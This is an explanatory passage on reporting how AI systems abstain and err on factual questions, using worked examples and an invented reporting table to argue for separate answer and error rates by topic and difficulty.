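A single score makes it hard to judge how well a system abstains. Zhang and colleagues compare a model that answers 5% of questions with 99% accuracy and one that answers 80% with 90% accuracy. The first answers only 0.05% of all questions wrongly, against 8% for the second, but it also answers only about 5% correctly, against 72%. Neither comparison shows which model is better at choosing what to withhold, because the models answer different shares of the questions.

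Summaries in system cards have the same problem. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that on factual questions without reference material, the model abstains less often than Mythos 5, gives more correct and more incorrect answers, and has a slightly lower net accuracy score. Suppose one model gives 50 right and 10 wrong answers to 100 questions, and another gives 62 right and 23 wrong. If the net score is right answers minus wrong ones, the models score 40 and 39, but 17% of the first model's answers are wrong, compared with 27% of the second's. Users need separate answer and error rates, broken down by topic and difficulty, because someone with a medical question can't learn from an overall comparison how often the medical answers are wrong.

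Phillips and colleagues propose reporting how far the achieved error rate is from the target, averaged over targets from 5% to 30%. This checks whether the system does what its developer promised, but an error rate two points below the target scores the same as one two points above. Publishing the achieved rate at each target would be more useful.

For the system in the invented example, a complete statement could look like this:

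| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Error | any false factual claim in a reply, as judged by human graders |
| Target | at most 10% of accepted answers wrong |
| Averaged over | all accepted answers to factual questions; no guarantee for any group or single question |
| Type of guarantee | high-probability, for this threshold, with δ of 5% |
| Calibration data | 1,000 independent questions from real traffic, one per conversation |
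| Result | 54 errors in 800 accepted answers; upper bound 8.4% |
| Easy questions | 87.5% answered; 14 errors in 700 answers (2%) |
| Hard questions | 50% answered; 40 errors in 100 answers (40%) |
| Withheld questions | passed to staff, whose errors are not included |
| Valid for | the named model version, prompt and score, and the mix of questions at the time |
| Dates | day of calibration and of the latest check on new traffic |

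The counts matter as much as the percentages because they show how uncertain the percentages are. With 40 errors in 100 answers, the true error rate on hard questions could be as high as about 49% at 95% confidence. The answer rates show whether a group has a low error rate only because the system refuses most questions in that group. The dates show whether the developer has checked the system since last changing the model or the prompt.
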